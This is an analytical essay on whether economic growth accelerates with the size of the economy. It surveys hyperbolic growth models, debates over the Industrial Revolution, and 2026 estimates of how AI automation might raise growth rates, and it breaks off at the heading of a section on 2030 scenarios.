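Kremer's article gives a reason why growth might depend on size. Inventing a better plough costs the same whether a hundred people use it or a hundred million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use them:

growth of technology = c × population

where c measures how inventive people are. In a Malthusian economy, better technology then feeds more people instead of making them richer. How many more depends on land's share, roughly the proportion of output that goes to landowners:

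growth of population = growth of technology / land's share

If land's share is one-third, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people. Putting the two equations together gives

growth of population = (c / land's share) × population

which is the hyperbolic equation with B equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When he estimated B from the data, he got 1.03 using all the periods and 1.22 excluding periods after 1960. He thought any bias in McEvedy and Jones's population figures would work against his hypothesis, because the two seemed to expect population to level off between major inventions.

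A correlation between two things that both rose over time is weak evidence, so Kremer also looked at places that could not share ideas. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. The table compares each region's population density around 1500 with the density Kremer's model gives when he sets c to match the Old World.

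| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' levels of technology followed the same order as their sizes. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that all five regions would fall in order of size by chance only once in 120 times.

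That is suggestive, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of climate and of the plants and animals available to farm. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas. To match the Old World, Kremer has to assume that population affects growth about six times as strongly as it does in his world data.

### Adding chance to the curve

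Kremer's method treats each period's growth as a point near a line. A shock such as the Black Death does more than move one point, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly afterwards. Roodman borrowed mathematics from the pricing of financial options to take this into account. Roughly, his model is

growth = s × y^B + constant + random shock

where the constant allows for steady decay or gain. The shocks arrive continuously, and each one affects all later growth.

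He fitted the model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and used it to simulate alternative histories. In his account for Open Philanthropy, one simulated economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way, and the probability of never exploding is practically zero.

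To see how errors in ancient data affect the date, Roodman multiplied the earliest figures by about 0.4 in one test and about 2.7 in another, with smaller changes for later years. The date hardly moved. Replacing output with population changes it far more.

| Data | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
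| The same, with early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The data from recent decades are better, but the model fits them less well. Roodman refitted the model using only the data before each date and checked where actual output fell in the range of predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, meaning that the predicted chance of growth that fast was only about one in twenty. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included early industrial growth. All four output figures since 1990 fell at low percentiles. Independent random shocks would rarely produce such runs of high and low results. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century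 growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies.

Recent growth has been well below what the model implies. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 has output growing 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but the actual rate was about 3.6 percent. The model calculates growth from the size of the economy and does not use the recent growth rate. Putting the actual rate into the formula for the time left moves the date to about 2070. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median date was 2031, so 19 more years of data moved it 16 years later.

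He takes the curve seriously anyway because ordinary growth theory produces something similar. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then adds 4 units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

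If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled every generation, from 1 to 2 to 4. Growth doesn't accelerate in standard models because they assume that technology and labour grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman therefore thinks that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth, and that the last two centuries could be a temporary pause in the acceleration.

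### Garfinkel's case for a change of phase

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argues that the evidence fits a single transition around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a long acceleration. Proponents of both views agree that growth is faster now than in 1700, but disagree about whether it was already speeding up during the preceding ten thousand years. The data for that period are extremely poor. Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

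Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one date at a time. B became significantly greater than 0 only once the data reached about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight made B significant earlier, but mostly because of a single figure, for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. He also points out that a series with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2 percent afterwards would give a B above 0. A positive B for the whole of history therefore doesn't show whether growth accelerated over a long period or jumped once.

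Raising the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the early acceleration. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700. Average growth doubles, from 0.038 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.075 percent after it. If 294 million people had been alive in the year 1, growth would have averaged 0.043 percent a year in both periods. A population of 294 million is 73 percent above Kremer's figure, just inside the 75 percent margin of error that the HYDE database gives for the date. Kremer's figure comes from McEvedy and Jones, whose total was lower than other scholars'.

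Radiocarbon counts don't show a smooth acceleration either. Garfinkel finds that in many regions population rose sharply, then grew little or declined for a long period. Researchers often attribute the sharp rise to intensive farming. Surges at different times in different regions could still add up to a smooth world total.

He gives several other reasons for favouring a change of phase. Most prominent economic historians describe the Industrial Revolution that way. The switch to fossil fuels removed a soft limit that dependence on land had put on growth. Countries today also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size. South Korea's growth rate may have been about ten times North Korea's for much of their history, so bad institutions can hold growth far below its potential, and removing such an obstacle can raise it.

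Britain's lead is the hardest fact to explain on the hyperbolic view. China had about thirty times as many people, but historians usually find very little technical progress there at the time. Kremer's partial answer is that ideas cross borders, so his theory predicts the pace of invention for the whole world but not which country will lead. He notes that Belgium was richer than the more populous Zaire because it was better at using technology, wherever it was invented.

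Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. He regards differences of several centuries between regions as ordinary random variation, and thinks China would probably have industrialized eventually. Garfinkel replies that there is little sign China was heading toward industrialization. By the estimates he cites, its industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and real income per person fell by about a quarter. Because the theory allows for five hundred years of random variation, it is very hard to refute with the history of any one country, and that history doesn't support it either.

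### What the replies change

Christiano largely accepts that the population data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He thinks discarding them does little to help Garfinkel's argument, because it removes some of the main evidence against acceleration as well as one sign of it. The remaining comparisons, over longer periods and in the better data since 1500, still show growth speeding up.

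Christiano also objects that the alternative has too many adjustable parameters. A model with three exponential eras needs a growth rate for each era and a date for each change, so it should fit better than a simpler model even if it is wrong. Roodman's model has four adjustable parameters, and each of Hanson's has eight. Even so, Christiano says, three exponentials fit the data since 1500 terribly, because growth rose gradually over several centuries. Hanson had the same problem and had to add an unexplained extra mode or stretch the industrial transition over 430 years. Garfinkel's version avoids it by allowing a change of phase to take centuries, but makes few testable predictions.

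Roodman replies that much of Garfinkel's essay tests and rejects Kremer's finding that B equals 1. But output reaches infinity in finite time for any B above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55, so rejecting 1 does little to show whether past growth suggests an explosion. Garfinkel agrees that B above 0 is the more important hypothesis and says he never fully rewrote the essay around it. His finding that B was not clearly above 0 before about 1750 still stands, but the data are too poor for it to be evidence that B was 0.

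Roodman also concedes that it is quite plausible that growth accelerated in episodes, and he puts significant weight on those episodes being over. But he doubts that episodic growth implies a much calmer future, because Hanson's episodes also lead to extremely fast growth. Garfinkel partly agrees, and says that someone who knew only that the growth rate had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent.

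Garfinkel seems right about the distant past, where nobody can tell a steady acceleration from one or two jumps. For forecasting, it matters more whether a larger economy still produces faster growth. The evidence on that is much better, and it counts against the view that growth accelerates with the size of the economy.

### Why acceleration stopped around 1960

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Women had an average of five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. In 2019, when there were 7.7 billion people, population growth should have been about 4 percent a year on Kremer's line, but it was about 1 percent. This 3-point shortfall is about as large as the gap between the 6.5 percent output growth on Roodman's curve and the actual 3.6 percent.

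Kremer explains why output eventually had to grow faster than population. As population grows, technology improves faster and can support ever faster population growth, but people can only have so many children. De Long put the growth of a well-fed preindustrial population at about 2.5 percent a year. Kremer's line reaches that rate at 4.8 billion people, a total the world passed in the 1980s. Lower death rates raise the limit on population growth somewhat but don't remove it. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person has to rise.

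At low incomes, extra output meant more surviving children, but once incomes are high, further increases lower the birth rate. Kremer lists several reasons, including the higher value of parents' time, especially mothers', when wages are high, and the cost of educating children. Economists call the change from high birth and death rates to low ones the demographic transition. After it, extra output no longer leads to more workers and inventors, which removes one of the main parts of the feedback that drove the acceleration.

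In the simplest version of Kremer's model, technological progress would keep speeding up as long as population kept growing, however slowly. He also considers a version by the economist Charles Jones in which improvements become harder to find as technology advances. In that version, the long-run growth rate of technology is proportional to the growth rate of population, not to population size. A steadily growing population then produces steady economic growth, which is roughly what the richest countries have had. If population stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

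Roodman notes a difficulty with this explanation. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed nearly constant. But the United States also uses ideas from abroad, and a growing share of its people have worked in research. Both could have offset slower population growth for a long time, but the share of people in research cannot rise forever.

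### What would have to replace population growth

A simplified version of Roodman's model shows what acceleration now requires. Suppose the economy increases everything it can produce more of by 1 percent, including its past spending on research. Output then rises by

percentage rise in output = share of inputs that grow with output + percentage rise in technology

If the total is more than 1, output rises faster than the inputs that produce it. This leaves more to reinvest for each unit of input, so growth speeds up. If the total is less than 1, the feedback fades, and growth settles at a rate set by outside factors, such as population growth.

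Roodman's illustration gives land a share of 0.1 and labour, capital and skills 0.3 each. Using American data for 1930 to 2015, he estimates that each doubling of technology cut the progress from a dollar of research to about an eighth of its previous level. At that rate, 1 percent more accumulated research raises technology by only about 0.25 percent.

| What grows with output | Share of inputs | Rise in technology | Total |
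|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, skills and people | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Capital and skills only | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The economy accelerates if the feedback includes people, even though ideas are getting much harder to find, but it doesn't accelerate if the feedback leaves them out. The shares are only illustrative, but they show why falling birth rates could end the acceleration even as research spending kept rising.

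A replacement for population growth would have to be something that the economy can make more of as it grows and that can do people's work, including research. Adding ordinary machines is not enough, because they already count as capital and still need people to run them. AI that can replace workers and researchers is the obvious candidate.

Restoring this part of the feedback would not by itself reproduce the long-run curve. A total of 1.15 corresponds to a B of about 0.13, so a tenfold larger economy would grow about 1.35 times as fast instead of 3.5 times. Starting from growth of 3.6 percent a year, the curve would reach infinity in more than 200 years instead of 50. A B of 0.55 would require 1 percent more accumulated research to raise technology by about 1.3 percent, roughly five times as much as in the American data.

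## Two 2026 estimates that apply the industrial precedent to AI

Extrapolating from the Industrial Revolution with either Hanson's growth modes or the hyperbolic curve gives growth far faster than any in history. Two works from 2026 start from the same event but estimate growth of 4.1 and 2.8 percent a year. The higher estimate multiplies expected growth by a little over two, and the lower one adds less than a percentage point.

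### Past revolutions in a climate model

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, wanted to know how much AI would add to global warming, which depends heavily on how much it speeds up growth. They added an AI industry to DICE, a model of the world economy and climate that Nordhaus developed. In DICE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output every five years between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. Output comes from capital K and labour L:

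output = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

where A is total factor productivity and γ is capital's share of income. AI affects both A and γ. As the AI industry grows, γ rises towards a ceiling, which represents machines taking over tasks from workers. AI also speeds up research:

growth of A = baseline growth + θ × extra AI output × A^(−β)

Extra AI output is what the AI industry produces beyond the amount already implicit in DICE. θ sets how much this output helps, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

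Ye and her co-authors ran the model with AI that resembles earlier computing, which they call a lower bound, and with AI that resembles an industrial revolution, which they call an upper bound. The growth rates are for output per person, before any damage from climate change.

| | No added AI | Like computing | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capital's share | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
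| β | – | 3.1 | 2 |
| Growth in 2100 (% a year) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Doubling time (years) | 39 | 33 | 17 |
| Extra warming by 2100 (°C) | – | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the computing case, which is very cautious, AI raises total factor productivity by only 0.265 percent over a decade. That is half of a central estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which is itself near the bottom of the range. Most of the other estimates that Ye and colleagues survey are between 0.1 and 2 percentage points a year. By 2100, AI in this case makes people 14 percent richer than they would otherwise have been.

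They found little direct evidence for the industrial case, so they collected growth multiples for three past revolutions. The last column multiplies each by 1.8 percent, the growth rate DICE projects for 2100.

| Revolution | What grew | Growth before and after | Multiple | Applied to 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, about 1760–1840 | Productivity in England | 2 to 5% a decade | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Technological, about 1870–1914 | World output per person | 0.54 to 1.20% a year | 2.24 | 4.0 |
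| Digital, after 1970 | World output per person | 1.20 to 2.50% a year | 2.08 | 3.7 |

The English figure comes from Bouscasse and colleagues, and the other two from Maddison's data. Ye and colleagues chose the model's parameters so that growth in 2100 would be about 2.3 times the baseline, close to the average of the three multiples. The 4.1 percent is therefore an assumption about AI taken from history, and they use the model to estimate the consequences for the climate.

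Reaching that target also meant replacing an estimated value of β with an assumed one. The computing case uses a β of 3.1, estimated from American research data, so each doubling of productivity cuts the effect of AI on research to less than an eighth. The industrial case uses an assumed β of 2, so each doubling cuts the effect only to a quarter.

The target depends heavily on the multiple used for England. Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model gives a multiple of 5 instead of 2.5, which would raise the average of the three to 3.1 and growth in 2100 to 5.6 percent. Using Clancy's multiple of 15 for British output per person instead would raise growth to 11.6 percent.

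All three multiples are also small partly because each compares an era with the one just before it. World growth per person rose from 0.54 to 2.50 percent across the second and third revolutions, a multiple of 4.6. Multiplying this by the English multiple gives a product of 11.6 for all three, and 11.6 times 1.8 percent is 21 percent a year. The product is only a rough figure because it combines one country's productivity with world income. Whether to use the product or the average as the precedent depends on whether one regards steam, electricity and computers as stages of a single industrial revolution or as three revolutions. Hanson's two fitted curves differ on the same point.

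Growth of 4.1 percent is faster than in every standard scenario that climate scientists use, and Ye and colleagues call it "explosive". Economists who write about AI usually reserve that word for growth of 20 to 30 percent a year or more.

### Computers or catch-up

Both the low and high cases draw on the digital revolution. The low case is based on computing's modest effect on long-run growth, while the high case uses a doubling of growth after 1970 as one of its three precedents. Both claims can be true only if something other than computers caused most of the doubling.

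Growth did not double in the United States, the country that led the way in computing. Halperin lists running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web as technologies that continued the same 2 percent trend in American output per person. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, counts only one brief burst of faster productivity growth since the 1970s.

The world average did rise, but the timing does not fit computers as the cause. By Hanson's figures, world output has doubled every 24 years since 1980, or grown about 2.9 percent a year. Population grew about 1.4 percent a year over the same period, which leaves growth of about 1.5 percent per person. From 1950 to 2024, world output per person grew 2.07 percent a year, so growth must have been faster before 1980, when few businesses had computers. These series weight countries differently and are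 not exactly comparable, but they make 2.50 percent look high for the years after 1970. Using 1.5 percent instead would make the digital multiple about 1.25.

The appendix does not give the years behind each average, so it is hard to know where the 2.50 percent comes from. The appendix dates the technological revolution to about 1870–1914 and the digital one to after 1970. The long boom after the Second World War falls between them, and a comparison that skips those decades would attribute an earlier acceleration to computers.

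Most of that acceleration happened because poorer countries stopped falling further behind richer ones. In Roodman's series, world output per person grew 1.4 points a year faster after 1950 than between 1820 and 1950, and only 0.5 points of that came from the frontier. Halperin gives the examples of Japan and South Korea, which at the start of the twentieth century were about as poor as sub-Saharan Africa is today. Much of the technology they adopted as they caught up was mechanical or electrical.

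The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the multiple of 2.24 for 1870–1914. Trend growth in British output per person hardly changed in those years, while more countries were starting to industrialize. But American productivity growth sped up around 1890, so new technology at the frontier was clearly part of the cause.

There is some justification for using world averages, since DICE models the whole world and AI might help poor countries adopt better methods faster. But catch-up growth requires a large existing gap and ends when that gap closes. To measure a new technology's effect on growth at the frontier, the digital multiple should be about 1. The average of the three multiples is then 1.9, and projected growth in 2100 is 3.4 percent instead of 4.1 percent.

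### From a multiple of 15 to 2.8 percent

Clancy uses British output per person, which grew 0.07 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution and 1.02 percent after it. He is responding to an argument about whether AI could bring growth of more than 20 percent a year. Many people find that hard to believe because nothing like it has ever happened. The usual reply is that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth just as hard to believe, and they would have been wrong.

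He objects that they had already experienced fast growth. Ten times the old British average of 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent a year, which a good harvest could easily produce. If yearly growth followed a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 percentage points, it would have exceeded 0.7 percent in about 38 percent of years. With a standard deviation of 6 points, it would have done so in about 46 percent. Today, ten times a 2 percent average is 20 percent. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is nine standard deviations above the average, and on a bell curve it would essentially never happen.

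Clancy then uses the standard deviation as a unit of measurement. In place of asking how many times faster growth became, he asks how large the rise was compared with the normal variation from year to year, and applies a rise of the same relative size to the present:

new rate = present rate + (1.02 − 0.07) × (standard deviation now / standard deviation then)

He estimates that growth in the richest economies would rise from 2 percent a year to about 2.8 percent. That is a rise of 0.8 points, compared with Britain's 0.95, so today's standard deviation has to be about 0.84 times the earlier one. For example, if the standard deviation was 2.4 points then and is 2 points now, Britain's rise was 0.95 / 2.4, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and the same rise today is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8 points. Any other pair with the same ratio gives the same result.

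A large advantage of this approach over multiples is that it hardly depends on how close to zero the old growth rate was. Removing the jump after the Black Death lowers the old British trend from 0.07 to 0.026 percent. This raises the multiple from 15 to about 39, and a projection from 2 percent growth rises from 30 to about 78 percent a year. Clancy's result rises only from 2.8 to 2.84.

### Harvests as a yardstick

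Yearly variation is a reasonable unit for the argument about incredulity, though other purposes may call for a different one. People in 1700 had seen good and bad years, so a forecast of 1 percent growth for the following year would not have surprised them.

A forecast of 1 percent growth every year for a lifetime would have been far outside past experience, because bad years in the old economy had cancelled out the good ones. Over 63 years, the length of Clancy's new era, output per person rises by 90 percent at 1.02 percent a year and by less than 5 percent at 0.07 percent.

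Growth can vary widely from year to year while its long-run average barely changes, as harvests show. If a poor harvest cuts output by 5 percent and the next one is normal, growth is about −5 percent in one year and +5 percent in the next. These two years greatly increase the standard deviation but leave average growth over fifty years unchanged, unless the bad harvest falls in the first or last year, which shifts the average by only 0.1 percentage points.

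That seems to describe England before 1663, when Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth was 0.03 percent a year, give or take 0.03. The later trend of 1.03 percent is higher by more than thirty times that margin. The size of an equivalent departure today depends on how precisely one thinks the modern trend is known. With a margin of 0.1 points either way, it would bring growth to about 5 percent a year, and with a margin of 0.3 points, to about 12 percent. These figures are no firmer than Clancy's 2.8 percent, since there is no economic reason that the size of a revolution should scale with statistical error, but they show how much his result depends on the choice of unit.

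Measurement error also lowers Clancy's figure. Historians estimate medieval output from scattered records of farms, trades and towns, and errors that vary from year to year look like real fluctuations. These errors inflate the standard deviation for the earlier era, which makes the Industrial Revolution seem smaller. If they doubled the measured standard deviation, the true rise was twice as large in Clancy's units, and his method would give 3.6 percent instead of 2.8. Filling gaps in the records with smooth lines would have the opposite effect.

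The use of the modern standard deviation causes a stranger problem. When governments and central banks succeed in softening recessions, yearly growth varies less. Under Clancy's formula, halving today's standard deviation would also halve the projected effect of a new industrial revolution, from 0.8 points to 0.4. The formula would also project a larger boost from the same technology for a country with more severe recessions. It is hard to see why either should be true.

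His argument is convincing as a warning about multiples, because a fifteenfold rise from almost nothing is a much smaller change in percentage points than a fifteenfold rise from 2 percent. The argument is much less convincing as an estimate of how AI would affect growth if it were as important as steam.

### The rules side by side

The table applies several readings of the industrial precedent to a starting growth rate of 2 percent a year in output per person. The last column shows how many times larger income would be after ten years of continuously compounded growth at the new rate.

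| Rule | New growth rate (% a year) | Doubling time | Income after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 35 years | × 1.2 |
| Clancy's scaling | 2.8 | 25 years | × 1.3 |
| Add Britain's 0.95 points | 2.95 | 23 years | × 1.3 |
| Multiply by 2 | 4 | 17 years | × 1.5 |
| Multiply by 2.3 (average in Ye and colleagues) | 4.5 | 15 years | × 1.6 |
| Multiply by 11.6 (their three multiples combined) | 23 | 3 years | × 10 |
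| Multiply by 15 (British output per person) | 30 | 2.3 years | × 20 |
| Multiply by 60 (Hanson) | 120 | 7 months | × 160,000 |

Hanson's 60 is a multiple for total world output. Most growth in output before industry came from population, so the multiple was not meant for income per person. The other rows differ mainly depending on whether the Industrial Revolution is treated as adding to the growth rate or multiplying it, and whether the old era is the preceding century or the whole Middle Ages.

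*The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) reports that Britain's total output grew 2.3 percent a year in its strongest years, about the same as the 2.2 percent that the United States averaged from 2000 to 2025. What a repeat would mean for growth today depends heavily on whether the British acceleration is measured in percentage points or as a multiple. Measured in points, a repeat would add only one or two to the current rate. But 2.3 percent was also several times Britain's rate a century earlier, and a similar multiple today would start from a rate that is already about that high.

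Economists who forecast AI's effects directly tend to give figures in the lower half of the table. Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and they think even that would be massive. Their figure is for total output, but they still expect by about 2040 roughly the growth rate that Ye and her co-authors' upper bound reaches only in 2100. Some people in the AI industry expect much more. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that mentions 30 percent and beyond.

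Anthropic's economic scenarios cover much of this range, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent a year. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) likens the highest to China's growth over the 25 years in which it went from poverty to advanced technology. The comparison is generous, since China averaged closer to 10 percent. China's growth was also another case of catch-up, which the leading economies can't repeat because they have nobody to copy.

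Halperin argues that the choice depends on whether one takes as a guide the last 150 years of steady 2 percent growth or the much longer record of accelerating growth. New data will reveal a large acceleration sooner than a small one. If growth varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, as it roughly has in the United States since the Second World War, a rise from 2 to 4 percent would be distinguishable from normal variation after about four years. Growth of 30 percent would be obvious within one year. A rise to Clancy's 2.8 percent would take about 25 years to confirm, so an acceleration of that size could already have begun without yet being detectable.

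## Whether AI would repeat the causes of past accelerations

Projecting future growth from a historical multiple is only a guess unless something would make growth speed up again. The best-developed candidate is a feedback loop in which higher output supports a larger population, more people produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output further. The loop weakened once richer families began having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that AI could restore it. If AI systems can do people's work, including research, a richer economy can build more of them, and the ideas they produce make it richer still.

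In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson examined whether economics rules out growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100, and concluded that such growth is plausible but far from certain. He also does not treat steady 2 percent growth as a safe default, because in most models that explain technical progress, growth stays steady only if some parameter has exactly the right value. He favours Charles Jones's explanation, in which steady growth depends on a growing population, so he expects growth to slow as population growth slows unless something replaces human researchers.

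### Labour that investment can produce

A small production function shows what changes when machines can replace people:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.4

Suppose an economy invests a fixed share of its output in equipment and research, and each doubling of accumulated research raises technology by about 25 percent. That figure matches the estimate from Bloom and his co-authors that Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. The table compares an economy with a fixed number of workers to one where investment can also produce AI workers. In both, everything that investment can produce takes 10 years to double for the first time.

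| What doubles | Output rises by a factor of | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and research | 2^0.4 × 1.25 = 1.65 | 12 years |
| Capital, research and labour | 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 | 8 years |

As in Roodman's model, growth speeds up only if output rises faster than the inputs that produce it, which here requires AI workers.

Growth can accelerate without full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if the exponents of the inputs that investment can produce add up to more than 0.68. Capital's exponent here is 0.4 and labour's is 0.6, so AI would have to take over just under half of labour's 0.6.

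The acceleration is gradual, however. Even with complete automation, an economy ten times larger would grow only about 1.75 times as fast, and the growth rate would rise tenfold only after output had risen about 13,000-fold. A sudden jump in growth would instead have to come from AI workers being cheap to make.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this with a second model, which has no technical progress at all. Investment simply adds AI workers and ordinary capital. Their result is equivalent to

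growth = 30% × (s / 0.2) × (15,000 / c)^0.7

where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job. The $15,000 comes from dividing an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs by how much a dollar of hardware performs. An economy that invests a fifth of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country, would then grow 30 percent a year.

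That figure is sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that AI software uses computation as efficiently as the brain does. If it were less efficient, so that an AI worker cost $150,000, growth would be 6 percent. The second is that equipment depreciates much more slowly than 30 percent a year, which is about the rate Oliner and Sichel found for personal computers. Using that rate for AI workers and 5 percent for other capital, the same equations give growth of about 10 percent instead of 30. That is still five times today's rate, and it assumes no new inventions after the AI itself.

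### Why earlier technologies would be a poor guide

Electricity and computers changed most people's work without speeding up American growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu's theory predicts that growth will accelerate if AI adds workers. Earlier technologies let each worker produce more but did not add workers, and population growth was slowing in the richer countries. The theory predicts no acceleration under those conditions.

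In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu adds that an acceleration of this size is "something of a historical norm", given the accelerations that followed farming and industry. Two cases are weak evidence for a norm, especially since the multiple for each can be below 3 or above 50. The argument about labour is stronger, but it applies only to AI that replaces most workers. AI that mainly helps people do their existing jobs would resemble computers, whose multiple is about 1.

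Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30 percent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. They say regulation is one of the main things that could prevent such growth, though they doubt that countries could keep up the necessary restrictions for long.

### Tasks that stay slow

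The production function above makes it fairly easy to substitute capital for labour. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a model in which substitution is harder, because the economy needs many tasks and cannot do without any of them. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the rest, and slow progress on those remaining tasks holds back the whole economy. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the model allows for almost complete automation with only limited growth.

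Charles Jones calls the tasks that machines cannot yet do weak links. How much they matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with workers and equipment free to move to wherever they are most needed,

output = old output / (a / √m + 1 − a)²

where a is the share of spending that went to the automated tasks beforehand, and m is the factor by which AI raises productivity in them. The table gives the factor by which output rises.

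| Share of tasks automated | Ten times as productive | A thousand times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 61 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 590 | 10,000 |

If AI did half of all tasks at no cost, output would only quadruple. Past a certain point, improving the AI at those tasks would add almost nothing to output, but automating more of the remaining tasks would still raise it a great deal.

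The table gives one-time gains in the level of output, and their effect on growth depends on how long they take. A fourfold gain adds 4.6 percentage points a year to growth if it takes 30 years, and 14 points if it takes ten. The extra growth then ends, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks or investment keeps adding to the stock of machines.

Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1, though Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume a value below 0.5. If the elasticity were close to 0, automating half of all tasks could at most double output, whereas if it were above 1, there would be no upper limit.

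In an article that 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*, Charles Jones argues that weak links will delay AI's effects but not prevent them. If AI automates nearly all of these links, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year, or at least 2.5 times the rate of the last 150 years. He expects this to take decades.

Simulations with a different model produced much faster growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, which surprised the modellers. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. In the weak-links example, automating 30 percent of tasks can at most roughly double output, enough to add 18 percentage points to annual growth for four years. Epoch's result therefore depends on something the example leaves out, most likely heavy investment in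 more AI and equipment during the transition.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour. They doubt that AI will soon bring double-digit growth in practice, because five assumptions would all have to hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and do not shift to personal services, scarce physical goods or anything else that still needs human work.
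- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest in order to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent a year is a multiple of 2 to 2.5. To show how large that is, they ask how much richer people expect to be in 15 years. Being twice as rich takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and being ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people 100 times as rich as today. If growth rises gradually, it has to end up above these rates to reach the same income in the same time.

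The second assumption restates the weak-links argument in terms of spending. The third goes further, since standard growth models assume that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. The Bennett School of Public Policy similarly complains that almost all economic studies of AI look at productivity and few examine what people would use the extra output for.

The fifth assumption looks unnecessary for double-digit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model produces such growth without any technical progress, provided AI workers are cheap enough. The first assumption matters much more, because slow adoption would spread even a very large gain over several decades.

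According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Moll thinks people in AI companies expect so much more growth than he does because they extrapolate from their own part of the economy to all of it. He says industry insiders did the same during Germany's gas crisis in 2022. Even if he is right about their reasoning, their forecasts could still be correct.

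### Three scenarios for 2030

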